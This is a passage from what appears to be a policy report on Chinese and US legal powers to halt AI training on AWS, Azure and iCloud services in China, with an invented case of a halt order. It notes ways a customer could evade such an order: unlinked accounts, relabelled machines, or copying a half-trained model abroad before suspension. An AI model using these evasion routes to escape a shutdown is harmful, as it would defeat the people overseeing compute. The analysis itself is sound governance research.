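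A draft cybercrime law may add further powers. The Ministry of Public Security published the draft in January 2026, and its 68 articles include new prevention duties, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026).

### The telecom licence

The Telecommunications Regulations bind the licensed operator as a telecom business. For Azure and iCloud, but not AWS, we are inferring that the company providing the service also holds the licence.

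The State Council revised the Regulations in February 2016 by Order No. 666, according to LexisNexis' *Telecommunications Regulations of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2016)* (2016). The revised text, available in English in AppInChina's *中华人民共和国电信条例 (2016修订)* (2016), gives an authority little basis for stopping a lawful workload. Under Article 61, a telecom operator must immediately stop transmitting banned content that it discovers in its public information services. Article 56 lists that content, which includes material that harms national security, spreads rumours or promotes terrorism. Like the similar rule in the Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 covers public output, not private computing.

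Article 63 lets MIIT use telecom facilities in an emergency to keep important communications working, if the State Council approves. MIIT might take bandwidth from cloud customers under this article, but the purpose is to keep a network running. MIIT's security rules for the industry also aim to keep networks "secure and unimpeded", according to DigiChina's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity Protection Management Rules* (2010).

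Article 40 of the Regulations forbids the operator to refuse, delay or suspend service without a proper reason, and Article 74 sets fines of up to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation. An operator that received only a phone call from an official would therefore have good reason to ask for a written order citing a law.

MIIT's main power is over the licence. Article 77 lets the issuing authority revoke it in serious cases of banned content, attacks on networks or illegal telecom business. The threat of revocation would probably persuade an operator to cooperate with almost any request. But revocation is poorly suited to stopping one workload, because it ends the operator's right to serve any of its customers.

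MIIT can also use licensing rules against a company that has no licence. Under Article 69, MIIT or its provincial branch can order a company doing unauthorised telecom business to correct the violation, and can confiscate its income and fine it three to five times that amount. In serious cases it can order the business to suspend operations. Before Sinnet took over, Beijing's regulator told AWS to suspend operations because it had no licence. To use the same power against Amazon or Microsoft now, officials would have to argue that the supplier, rather than its licensed partner, was running the cloud.

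### Data and terrorism

The Data Security Law comes closer to covering AI training, because training a model involves storing and processing data. It took effect in September 2021 and applies to data handling in mainland China. Article 27 requires those who handle data to manage its security throughout the process and take technical measures to protect it (National People's Congress, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021).

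Under Article 44, the responsible departments can summon an organisation or individual whose data handling poses a fairly large security risk and require changes. Article 45 sets penalties for failures to protect data. An organisation that refuses to correct them can be fined up to 2 million yuan, and the authority may suspend its business or revoke its licence.

If a company were training a model on stolen medical records, officials could tell it to stop. They could probably make the same demand of the cloud operator, which stores the records. But the risk has to concern the data. If the company had obtained all its data lawfully and protected it well, the law would be a poor basis for stopping the training over what the finished model might do.

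The Counter-Terrorism Law gives authorities stronger powers on much narrower grounds. Lawmakers last amended it in April 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Counterterrorism Law of the People's Republic of China*. It is aimed at telecom operators and internet service providers, and the licensed operators are almost certainly both. Article 18 requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption when authorities investigate terrorism (Mok, *PRC Anti-terrorism Law*, 2016). Article 19 requires them to monitor their networks for terrorist content, a duty that Covington's *China Enacts Broad Counter-Terrorism Law* (2016) described as new.

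The Cyberspace Administration, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security can order a company to stop transmitting terrorist or extremist information, according to Conventus Law (2016). Article 19 also lets them order the company to shut down related services. None of the six texts comes closer to an explicit power to halt a cloud service. Fines for refusing start at 200,000 yuan under Article 84, and in serious cases the police can detain responsible staff for up to 15 days.

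Article 61 gives officials further powers after a terrorist attack, including controlling the internet in a particular area and limiting the use of equipment. These powers might cover an AI system that helped attackers plan or carry out the attack, but they would not cover an ordinary commercial model.

### The Emergency Response Law

The revised Emergency Response Law, in force since 1 November 2024, has the broadest wording on equipment and business activity. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that happen suddenly and cause, or may cause, serious social harm, according to LexisNexis' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). AI does not appear in this definition, but officials could reasonably call a citywide power failure caused by an AI system an accident.

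The Emergency Response Law's powers are in its later articles, whose Chinese text appears in *Emergency Response Law 2024 Revision Comparison* (Wei, 2024). After a disaster, accident or public health incident, Article 73(4) lets the government in charge prohibit or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. An order to stop a workload fits this wording better than it fits the Cybersecurity Law's rules on transmission, since a training run uses equipment even if it sends nothing to the public.

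Article 74(2) lets the government control buildings, equipment and electricity supplies in a particular area during a public security incident. An authority could use this power to have a data center switched off. Article 75 gives the State Council, or departments it authorises, a more general power to take control measures when an emergency seriously disrupts the economy.

The government can use these powers only after an incident has occurred. During an official warning period beforehand, it can take other preventive measures only if a law, regulation or departmental rule already allows them. A precautionary pause in AI training would therefore probably need a new rule or another legal basis.

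A second problem could arise when the operator and the emergency are in different places. Article 78 requires organisations in the place where an emergency occurs to obey the government's orders and cooperate with its measures. If an AI agent running in Ningxia caused an accident in Shanghai, it isn't obvious that NWCD would be "in the place", or that Shanghai's government could give it orders. When an emergency involves two areas, Article 18 puts the next higher government they share in charge, which for two provinces is the State Council. In practice, Shanghai's officials might ask Ningxia's for help.

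Article 10 of the law requires measures to be proportionate, and officials who have several options must choose the one that best protects people's rights and affects others least. Suspending one customer would normally meet this requirement better than closing a region. Article 72 requires the government to state how long it expects the response to last, and Article 86 requires it to end the emergency measures once it has controlled the threat.

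Penalties for refusing are vague. Under Article 98, a company that refuses is ordered to comply and, if the refusal has serious consequences, faces administrative penalties under other laws. But a government facing a real emergency might not need the company's agreement. Article 12 lets governments at county level and above requisition equipment and facilities, which they must later return, with compensation. Officials could take over the machine rooms and have their own technicians turn off the servers.

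If these measures cannot control a national crisis, Article 103 says that the State Council or the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to declare a state of emergency. During a state of emergency, other laws or a new decision by the standing committee would determine what officials could do.

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

Seven agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. Of the six texts, only this one was written for AI, but it regulates services, not computing power. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides an English translation.

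The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company could therefore train a large model on AWS machines in Beijing and use it internally without falling under the measures. Some duties concern training, such as Article 7's rules on lawful data, but they bind only companies that provide a public service.

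Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that offers a service using generative AI, including through an API. If a company runs its chatbot on Azure, the company is the provider, and Blue Cloud only rents it the machines. If Blue Cloud itself offered a generative model to the public through Azure, it would probably become a provider too.

When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, correct the model through further training or similar methods, and report to the authorities. Penalties under Article 21 mostly follow other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, the authority starts with a warning, public criticism or an order to make corrections. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the authority orders it to suspend the service.

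A suspended chatbot must stop answering the public, but the measures don't require its owner to shut down the machines or stop training the next version.

### When officials would go to the customer first

For most problems with a single AI service, the law holds the customer responsible before the cloud operator. The generative AI measures bind the customer as the provider of the service, and the Data Security Law binds the customer because it decides what to do with the data. A customer that offers an online service is probably also a network operator, since Article 76 of the Cybersecurity Law doesn't require a provider of network services to own any equipment.

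If the customer ignored an order to suspend its chatbot, the generative AI measures would not by themselves require Sinnet or Blue Cloud to enforce the order. To compel either company to act, officials would need a second legal basis, such as an Article 52 order to stop the chatbot's banned output. Sinnet could also use its contractual right to suspend customers who break the law.

Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires operators of critical infrastructure to pass a national security review before they buy network products or services that could affect national security. If a power company used a cloud service without a required review, Article 67 would let the authority order the company to stop using the service and fine it one to ten times the purchase price. That order would end the power company's workloads on the foreign-branded cloud without any instruction to the company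 running the cloud. The law leaves officials to judge whether Azure or AWS is risky enough to need a review.

The Emergency Response Law also gives the company where an accident happens the first duty to respond. Under Article 78, it must control the source of danger, try to prevent further harm and report to the county government. If the company knew about the danger but failed to remove it, and a relatively serious accident followed, Article 96 lets officials order it to cease business and fine it up to 1 million yuan.

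Officials who wanted to pause all large training runs would probably start with the operators (Sinnet, NWCD or Blue Cloud), because only the operator of a service has its full customer list.

### The supplier's Chinese subsidiary

Amazon's subsidiaries in Beijing and Ningxia, Apple's in Guizhou and Microsoft's Chinese companies are all subject to Chinese law, even though their owners are foreign. But not every order to a cloud operator also binds them.

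The Emergency Response Law is the law that most clearly binds foreign providers' subsidiaries and staff in China. Articles 23 and 78 apply to organisations in general, so officials wouldn't need to show that Amazon's subsidiary operates a cloud before telling it to cooperate in the affected area. Article 105 also covers foreigners in China, so an American engineer working in Beijing would have the same duty to obey lawful emergency orders as a Chinese colleague.

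Whether an order under the Cybersecurity Law could bind the subsidiary depends on what the subsidiary does. Article 2 covers maintaining networks in China as well as operating them, so the subsidiary's technical work falls within the law's scope. But most of the law's powers to stop something apply only to network operators. If the subsidiary's engineers hold administrator rights over the Chinese cloud, officials could argue that it manages the network and is therefore an operator. That argument is much weaker if the engineers only answer questions and supply software updates.

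Officials might not want to make that argument, since it would imply that the operator had lent out its licence. It would be simpler to order Sinnet to stop the workload and leave Sinnet to ask Amazon for help.

The police have an easier way to reach the subsidiary. The definition of a network is so broad that almost any company with its own computer system could be a network operator, and Article 30 doesn't expressly limit the duty of assistance to the operator's own network. On a broad reading of these two provisions, the police could therefore require Amazon's subsidiary to help investigate a customer on Sinnet's cloud, but this is an inference that a court could reject.

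Article 29 also applies to everyone, so an engineer at Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary who knew that a customer was attacking other networks could not lawfully keep helping that customer, even if Blue Cloud had given no instructions.

The Apple company that provides Apple Accounts looks much more like a network service provider than Amazon's support companies do. An order to stop an account from spreading banned information could therefore go directly to that company, while an order about iCloud files would go to GCBD.

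Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, requires providers of network products and services to continue security maintenance until the agreed or prescribed period ends. Article 62 sets fines of up to 500,000 yuan for ending it early. The rule would probably cover a subsidiary that supplied the cloud software under its own contract, and it might also cover the American parent.

### Whether the American parent can receive an order

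None of the six texts clearly lets Chinese officials order Amazon in Seattle to stop a workload in China, though officials can write to the company. Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law does, however, make organisations outside China liable for activities that endanger the country's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the police ministry and other departments can freeze those organisations' assets or impose other sanctions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the article previously covered only threats to critical infrastructure.

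The Data Security Law also provides for legal action over data handling abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations, according to SESEC's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

If Amazon declined to help Sinnet carry out a halt order, officials would have to argue that doing nothing was an activity that endangered cybersecurity. They would have a better case if an engineer in Seattle logged in and restarted the workload, because that could count as interfering with the normal operation of another company's network, which Article 29 forbids. In either case, sanctions would work only because Amazon has assets and income in China.

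A possible exception would arise if the parent's own staff administered the Chinese cloud from abroad, because officials could then call the parent a manager of a network inside China. Article 2 concerns the network's location and doesn't mention the manager's. This reading is the least certain of all, and officials would still have no practical way to enforce an order in the United States.

Under Article 20 of the generative AI measures, if an AI service provided from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration asks other bodies to take technical measures against it, so enforcement does not depend on the foreign company. Those bodies would most likely block the service inside China, and the foreign company's data center would keep running.

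In the table below, "yes" means the wording covers the company in its usual role. "Inference" means the reading depends on facts about the partnership or on a broad interpretation.

| Power | Who can use it | Licensed operator | Supplier's Chinese subsidiary | Customer running the AI | American parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop banned content (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 52) | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Yes | Inference, if it manages the network or provides the service | Yes, if it offers an online service | Inference, if it runs the network from abroad |
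| Remove a security risk (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 58) | Provincial or higher departments | Yes | Inference, if it manages the network | Yes, if it offers an online service | Inference, if it runs the network from abroad |
| Restrict networks in an area (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 60) | State Council | Inference, though carriers are likelier | Inference | Inference | No |
| Stop unlicensed telecom business (Telecommunications Regulations, Art. 69) | MIIT and its provincial branches | Only if it exceeds its licence | Inference, if it really runs the cloud | No, unless it sells telecom services | Inference, if it really runs the cloud |
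| Correct risky data handling (Data Security Law, Art. 44) | Responsible departments | Yes | Inference, if it handles the data | Yes | Liability for harm, but no clear halt power |
| Shut down services with terrorist content (Counter-Terrorism Law, Art. 19) | Cyberspace Administration, MIIT, police, state security | Yes | Inference, if it provides the service | Inference, if it counts as an internet service provider | No |
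| Restrict equipment or business after an emergency (Emergency Response Law, Arts. 73–74) | Government in charge of the response | Yes, in the affected area | Yes, in the affected area | Yes, in the affected area | Only its staff in China |
| Suspend a public AI service (generative AI measures, Art. 21) | Responsible departments | Inference, if it offers its own model | Inference, if it offers its own model | Yes | No, but China can block a service from abroad |

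## How a licensed operator would carry out a halt order

Sinnet could probably cut off one named customer in the AWS Beijing region within a day, using its own customer records. An order to stop all AI training there would be much harder to carry out, because those records show who rents each machine but not what the machine is computing. No public record shows an operator receiving either kind of order, so the case below is invented.

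### An order against one company

Suppose a company called Qinghe Robotics is training a model in the Beijing region on 40 rented machines, each with eight NVIDIA A10G chips. The training software saves its progress every hour. The Beijing Communications Administration, MIIT's local branch, orders Sinnet to stop the training and keep the data. Suppose also that the order has a valid legal basis, although officials would struggle to find one for private training that has harmed nobody.

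Sinnet needs no technology to receive the order. The regulator has authority over Sinnet through the licence, and Sinnet's managers decide what to do next. Vague wording is the most likely cause of delay. For example, an order to "stop the training" would leave unclear whether Qinghe's website, which runs on the same account, may stay up, so Sinnet's lawyers would probably ask for a more detailed order in writing.

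The order would probably arrive as a letter or a phone call. MIIT requires data centers to run information security management systems, and one of the standards for these systems covers their interface, according to USITO's *MIIT Regulates Internet Information Security Management Systems*. That suggests an electronic link between operators and regulators, but it doesn't show that MIIT can use the link to order a shutdown.

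Sinnet's staff then look for Qinghe's account. They can find it without anyone's help because Sinnet verified Qinghe's business licence when Qinghe signed up. Under its privacy policy, Sinnet also collects the identity numbers of each customer's network security staff, so it should know whom to call.

But a company may have more than one account. AWS customers can join several accounts into an "organization", in which one account pays the bills and has full control over the others. Sinnet's service terms of June 2026 let a customer include accounts that its affiliates and current subcontractors use. Sinnet can see these links, but it could easily miss a contractor that was training Qinghe's model on its own, unlinked account.

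Next, Sinnet suspends the account, as its customer agreement allows. It almost certainly has a tool for this, since it bills customers and may suspend those who don't pay. The suspension has to disable both Qinghe's employee logins and the access keys its programs use, because training software can start new machines without anyone signing in.

Sinnet might want to call Qinghe before suspending its account, so that the company could save the last hour of work. But the warning would also give Qinghe time to copy the half-trained model to a computer abroad. Officials who cared about the model itself would want Sinnet to suspend the account before calling.

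The 40 machines may still be running at this point. An administrator can stop them through the control plane, but must first block new starts. Otherwise, if Qinghe has set a rule that 40 machines must always be running, the control plane will replace each one the administrator stops.

The administrator also has to choose whether to "stop" or "terminate" the virtual machines. Stopping a machine keeps its permanent disks, while terminating it normally deletes at least the system disk. Both erase the machine's memory and any temporary disks. Qinghe would lose up to an hour of training if it saved its progress to permanent storage, and all its progress if it used only temporary disks. Sinnet's terms allow it to terminate or replace rented machines because of failures, retirement of equipment or its own "other requirements", so the contract would not prevent either command.

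It is less certain who has the tools for this step. Sinnet sells spare capacity, called Spot Instances, on the condition that it may take the machines back without notice, so software in the region can already stop customers' machines. But that software acts automatically when capacity runs short or prices rise, and this doesn't prove that a Sinnet employee can pick out one customer's machines. If Sinnet's administrators lacked permission to do that, they would have to ask Amazon's engineers, which could cause the longest delay in the process.

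### Keeping the data and telling the customer

Sinnet can preserve Qinghe's data by leaving the permanent disks and stored files alone. China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025) summarises a January 2025 MIIT notice that requires data centers to protect customers' own training datasets and to set out each party's data security duties in their contracts.

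A long suspension could still put Qinghe's data at risk. Under clause 5.2 of its customer agreement, Sinnet may end the contract, but doesn't have to, if the problem behind a suspension remains after 30 days. If it did, Qinghe would have no guaranteed period to retrieve its files. An authority planning a three-month pause should therefore forbid Sinnet to end the contract.

The suspension also costs Qinghe money, because the agreement makes customers responsible for any fees Sinnet bills during it. If Qinghe refused to pay to store a model it could not use, Sinnet would have another ground for ending the contract. The order could prevent this by specifying who pays for storage.

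Sinnet is also responsible for telling Qinghe, but the suspension clause doesn't require it to give a reason or name the authority. Sinnet normally gives customers two business days to remove content that breaks the law or Sinnet's terms. If the government orders it to block the content, it may do so without warning, but must tell the customer promptly afterwards unless the law forbids telling them. Sinnet could use this rule if officials wanted to secure illegally obtained training data before Qinghe noticed.

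Qinghe's staff might call Amazon's support engineers anyway. Those engineers may know less about the order than Sinnet does, and they have no authority to lift it.

### The same order on Azure

Blue Cloud would take similar steps on Azure, where the published instructions are clearer about what happens to running machines. When Blue Cloud disables a subscription (the unit through which a customer rents and pays for services), its services stop and Azure releases their temporary storage. The customer can still sign in and look at its resources but can't change them, according to 21Vianet's *General Inquiries*.

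These instructions mainly concern customers who haven't paid. 21Vianet keeps an enterprise customer's data for 90 days after disabling the subscription, and then the system deletes it automatically. To keep the data through a longer halt, Blue Cloud would need to switch off the automatic deletion. Its staff restart enterprise subscriptions by hand, which is good evidence that they can turn a customer's services back on without Microsoft. They can probably turn them off without Microsoft too.

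### Finding every AI training job

If the regulator instead ordered Sinnet to stop all AI training in the region, without naming a company, Sinnet would have to work out what thousands of machines were doing. Its rental terms leave the contents of those machines to the customer. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the customer manages the operating system and applications inside each virtual machine, while the operator manages the physical server it runs on.

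Sinnet does have clues, most of which appear in its service terms.

| Clue | What it tells Sinnet | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine type | Which customers rent AI chips | The same chips run finished models, render graphics and process video |
| SageMaker records | Which jobs customers have started as training | Customers can train on ordinary rented machines instead |
| Names and tags | How customers label their machines | Customers can choose any label, or none |
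| Usage figures | How hard processors, disks and network links are working | Scientific simulations can look much like training |
| Software inventory | Which programs customers have installed | It covers only machines that customers manage with a particular AWS tool |

SageMaker is the easiest place to start, because a training job must be identified as one before the service can run it. Names and tags are also easy to search. Sinnet's terms exclude them from the customer content that it promises not to look at without good reason, so its staff could search for labels such as "train" without opening any files. A company could hide its training from this search by changing the labels.

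The usage figures are of limited help because Sinnet's terms mention processor use, data transfer and disk activity, but not how heavily the AI chips are used. Network traffic might be more useful. Machines that train one model together exchange results constantly, often for days, whereas traffic to a chatbot rises and falls with its users. But training a small model that fits on one machine produces no such traffic between machines.

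Even a good test would make many mistakes, because training is probably a minority of the work on these chips. If the region had 1,000 machines with AI chips and 100 of them were training models, a test that caught 90% of training and wrongly flagged 10% of everything else would flag 90 training machines and 90 others. If Sinnet stopped all 180, half of them would be doing something other than training, and ten training machines would keep running.

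Sinnet could check the flagged machines by asking customers about them. Its terms require customers to provide information about their content when Sinnet reasonably requests it to verify compliance with the agreement. Customers must also complete the official filings for generative AI services, which would help Sinnet identify public chatbots. Neither rule would reliably expose private training by a customer willing to lie. Sinnet could also read unencrypted disks if officials asked, but doing so for hundreds of machines would be slow.

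Officials would act faster by ordering Sinnet to stop every machine with AI chips and letting customers apply for exemptions. Sinnet can find those machines from its billing records. This would disrupt companies that weren't training anything, and some that depend on the region for nearly everything they do. Jeff Barr wrote on the AWS News Blog that Momenta, a Chinese self-driving start-up, had deployed its autonomous driving work in the Beijing region. Such an order might stop Momenta's development work and any finished models it was running there. The order would miss small models that customers train on ordinary processors.

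### Shutting down the whole region

An order to close the entire region would require no search. Administrators with the necessary rights could block any virtual machine from starting and then stop all those already running. If they lacked those rights, Sinnet could still shut the region down from the machine rooms without Amazon's software or permission.

Sinnet (光环新网) has many employees who know how to run a data center. According to its annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), data centers are one of its two main businesses, and it brought 26,000 new racks into service in 2025. It can switch off servers and cut the power, including the backup supplies, but it would need crews in all three availability zones.

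NWCD appears to have similar control in Ningxia. According to a local government record of an August 2024 energy inspection, cited by BTW Media, NWCD operates the Amazon data center in the city of Zhongwei. NWCD sent its own data center and energy managers to the inspection. This is better evidence than AWS's descriptions of the partnership, because the inspectors were checking electricity use and had no reason to exaggerate NWCD's independence.

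NWCD also has its own network number and exchanges traffic with the networks of all three big Chinese carriers. Its engineers could take the region off the public internet by signaling those networks to stop sending traffic to the region's addresses. Training already under way would continue. To stop it through the network, the engineers would have to disconnect the servers from one another, since a model being trained across 40 machines can't progress if the machines can't exchange results.

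Physical methods are hard to limit to one customer. Each of Qinghe's eight-chip machines probably takes up a whole server, so technicians could in principle switch off those 40 servers without affecting anyone else. But they would need to know which 40, and that information is in the control plane. Sinnet's staff would need permission to look it up, even if they weren't permitted to stop the machines through software.

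A full shutdown would disrupt a wide range of businesses. AWS names Samsung, Siemens, Philips and Nike among the global companies that have used its China regions. Officials would have to accept this damage in order to stop what may be a modest amount of AI training.

### How much control the operator really has

One view is that Sinnet is a legal front that signs contracts and collects payments while Amazon runs the cloud. The media reports from 2017 that Amazon kept 90 per cent of the income are consistent with this view. But when the Ningxia region opened that year, Data Center Knowledge wrote that AWS had "very little to do with actually providing cloud services" there. If that were also true in Beijing, Sinnet could carry out every step of the Qinghe order alone.

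AWS gives the clearest support for the view that the operator has working control. It says the operator "operates, manages and controls" everything from the building up to the virtualization layer, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. The operator also fixes flaws in this infrastructure, configures its devices and trains its own employees. Anyone with full control of the virtualization layer can stop a customer's virtual machine without the customer's password.

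However, the statement closely follows the one AWS publishes for its other regions, with "Cloud Service Provider" in place of "AWS". It describes who is responsible for each layer of the system, but not whose employees have the passwords.

The documents are also ambiguous about updates. The customer agreement says that Amazon's companies "develop and maintain" the technology, while Sinnet's service terms say that Sinnet may apply upgrades, patches and bug fixes. The most natural explanation is that Amazon writes an update and Sinnet approves or installs it. But Amazon could also install updates through an automated system that Sinnet only authorises, which would give Amazon's engineers a technical route into the Chinese cloud. Amazon kept the intellectual property in its services when it sold its Beijing hardware (SiliconANGLE, 2017), so Sinnet presumably can't freely rewrite the software.

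Amazon's staff help with faults. Sinnet says in its privacy policy that it works closely with Amazon's companies to operate the services, and that it may share customers' personal information with them for technical and customer support. In Ningxia, BTW Media found that the incident contact for NWCD's network has an amazonaws.cn email address. Amazon employees might therefore respond to incidents there, but both Chinese operators use that domain for their AWS services, so the address could equally belong to NWCD's own staff.

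Microsoft is more open about its role in support. Its *Azure Go China Playbook* says that when a customer with an enterprise support plan reports a fault in the Chinese version of Azure, a senior engineer "from the technology licensor", meaning Microsoft, contacts the customer. It also says that Microsoft has no access to customer data on 21Vianet's cloud. Both can be true, because an engineer can often diagnose a fault from error messages and tell Blue Cloud's staff what to do. But Microsoft might still be able to stop a machine without access to the customer's data.

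The biggest gap in the public evidence is who has administrator access. AWS's *Amazon Web Services Compliance* says that both China regions have passed independent security assessments, including level 3 of China's graded protection scheme for computer systems, but it doesn't say who holds the administrator accounts. Better evidence probably exists for Azure, because Microsoft lists SOC reports, which are independent audits of a company's internal controls, among the Chinese service's certifications. These audits normally examine who has privileged access, and customers can ask for the results.

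Sinnet's accounts show its financial stake in the partnership more clearly than its technical role. 光环新网's *2024年度财务决算报告* (2025) describes the company as the operator of the Beijing region and reports 2024 cloud revenue of 5.1 billion yuan, or 70% of Sinnet's total. That figure also includes an advertising software business, and it doesn't show how much Sinnet paid Amazon. Still, a company this dependent on cloud revenue has good reason to keep both the regulator and Amazon satisfied.

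One Sinnet employee has spoken as if the company could act on its own. When Sinnet told customers to remove unapproved VPNs in 2017, the employee warned, "we will shut down services", according to Fortune (2017).

The evidence suggests that Sinnet handles routine operations and relies on Amazon for difficult problems in software that Amazon wrote. Suspending one customer is routine for any cloud provider, and stopping that customer's machines probably is too. A tool that stops every training job and leaves everything else running probably doesn't exist in the Beijing region. Amazon's engineers would be the obvious people to build one, and if Amazon refused, Sinnet would have to use cruder methods.

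### Where the order stops

A halt order to Sinnet, even if fully carried out, would not affect AWS machines outside mainland China. The China regions have their own account system, web console and service addresses. AWS's *Amazon Web Services FAQs* says that login details for the China regions don't work in the global regions, and vice versa. An AWS data center in Singapore would therefore reject a stop command that a Sinnet administrator sent with a China-region login.

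AWS says its Beijing and Ningxia regions also have no direct connection to the private network that links its other regions. Customers connect the two over the public internet or a dedicated line rented from a Chinese carrier. AWS runs its Hong Kong region under its standard worldwide practices, so Hong Kong is on the global side. A mainland company with a global account could therefore have machines in Hong Kong that Sinnet cannot see or stop.

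If Qinghe had kept a recent copy of its model in Hong Kong or Singapore, it could resume training there under a global account as soon as it found enough machines. Resuming in Ningxia might be even quicker, because Qinghe's Beijing account also works there until NWCD suspends it. If the only copy was in Beijing, the suspension would block access to it, and Qinghe would have to restart training from the beginning. To prevent a restart abroad, Chinese officials would have to pressure Qinghe itself, which has a legal entity and staff in China.

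## What the American company can still stop or block

Amazon and Microsoft could probably make their partners' clouds unusable over months or years by withdrawing their technology. There is no public evidence that either could switch off its Chinese service at once. A supplier would find it even harder to keep a workload running after the operator had decided to stop it.

### Withdrawing the technology

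The AWS customer agreements provide for a break with Amazon. Under clause 5.2(b)(ii)(B), Sinnet may end a customer's contract immediately on notice if its relationship with a partner that supplies software, hardware or facilities expires or terminates, or if the partner requires it to change how it operates that technology. Western Cloud Data's agreement for Ningxia has the same clause.

Amazon can't use this clause to end customers' contracts, because the right belongs to the operator, Sinnet, which doesn't have to use it. Sinnet could keep serving customers with the software it already had. But customers whose contracts it ended would lose the usual 30 days to retrieve their data, so a dispute between Amazon and Sinnet could cause a company to lose a partly trained model.

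The technology licence is a separate agreement between supplier and operator. The customer agreements don't show how much notice Amazon must give Sinnet, which could be days or years.

Installed software normally keeps working after a licence ends. Some commercial programs contact their maker regularly and shut down if the licence has lapsed, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese versions of AWS or Azure do this.

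| Supplier's step | First hours | Following months |
|---|---|---|
| Stop giving technical support | Workloads continue | Difficult faults last longer |
| Withhold updates | Workloads continue | Security flaws stay open and new hardware may not work |
| End the licence | Workloads continue unless the operator stops them | The operator may have to close the service or replace the software |
| Send a stop command through an administrator account | Machines stop, if the supplier has such an account | The operator removes the account and restarts the machines |

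The decline would be hard to predict, and the region might run for months before a serious failure. Attackers could study the fixes Amazon released elsewhere to find flaws they could exploit in the Beijing region. The digital certificates that let machines recognise one another would expire, and Sinnet's engineers would have to replace them all.

Microsoft could not take away its partner's right to run a cloud, because the partner holds the licence. Microsoft has said that 21Vianet, which operates Azure in China, obtained its IRCS licence in August 2017. Blue Cloud could therefore lawfully offer a cloud built on other software, though moving its customers would be a huge job.

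Apple is in a stronger position because it writes the software on mainland users' devices and could suspend their Apple Accounts without touching GCBD's servers.

### What Washington could order

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The licence requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so Sinnet couldn't avoid it by putting the chips in another country. These rules may help explain why the chips AWS has announced for China are so modest. They don't affect chips that are already in China.

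The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also did not count letting foreigners use software on an American server as an export, provided they received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Sending software abroad, however, is an export. Amazon's updates have to reach machines in Beijing, so Washington could require a licence for any that Amazon sends from the United States.

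This distinction could have mattered for Huawei, which Microsoft once named as a customer of both Azure and Office 365 under 21Vianet. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and software. Under the bureau's older position, Blue Cloud could arguably have kept hosting Huawei's email, but giving Huawei copies of the Office programs would have been much riskier.

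A new rule narrowed that position on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that will give Chinese-headquartered companies a significant volume of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score on this measure is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. About 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would reach the threshold. The 320 A10G chips in the Qinghe example would reach a few per cent of it, and chips that slow also appear to fall outside the rule.

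The rule covers data centers "wherever located", which on its face includes Beijing. But the bureau was aiming at data centers in third countries, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). For a cloud region inside China, the rule probably adds little to the existing chip controls. The two exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster, are that it extends to software and technology associated with the chips and that it applies when a data center's use changes after delivery.

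The second exception, read literally, means Sinnet could need an American licence to rent out advanced chips it already owned. Data centers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The penalty is a loss of later supplies, so the existing machines would keep running.

The House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access, Tang reports. The bill would apply more clearly to AWS's global regions, where Amazon rents out the machines, than to the Beijing region, where the Chinese company Sinnet does. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Amazon would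 have less to report about Beijing because Sinnet keeps the customer records there.

Washington would be more likely to force a withdrawal if it acted against the operator by name. If it added Sinnet to the Entity List, Amazon would need licences to supply updates and spare parts subject to American export rules. Financial sanctions would go further. When the United States sanctioned five Chinese oil refineries, it required companies to freeze the refineries' assets, cut off supplies and refuse to deal with them. The same measure against Sinnet would oblige Amazon to end the partnership quickly. If Amazon held administrator rights in Beijing, Washington might also press it to use them. None of these measures would give American officials practical control over Sinnet's staff or machines.

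### American demands for data

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities with a warrant or similar legal order can make a provider hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. They could use it to seek a copy of a trained model, but not to stop the training.

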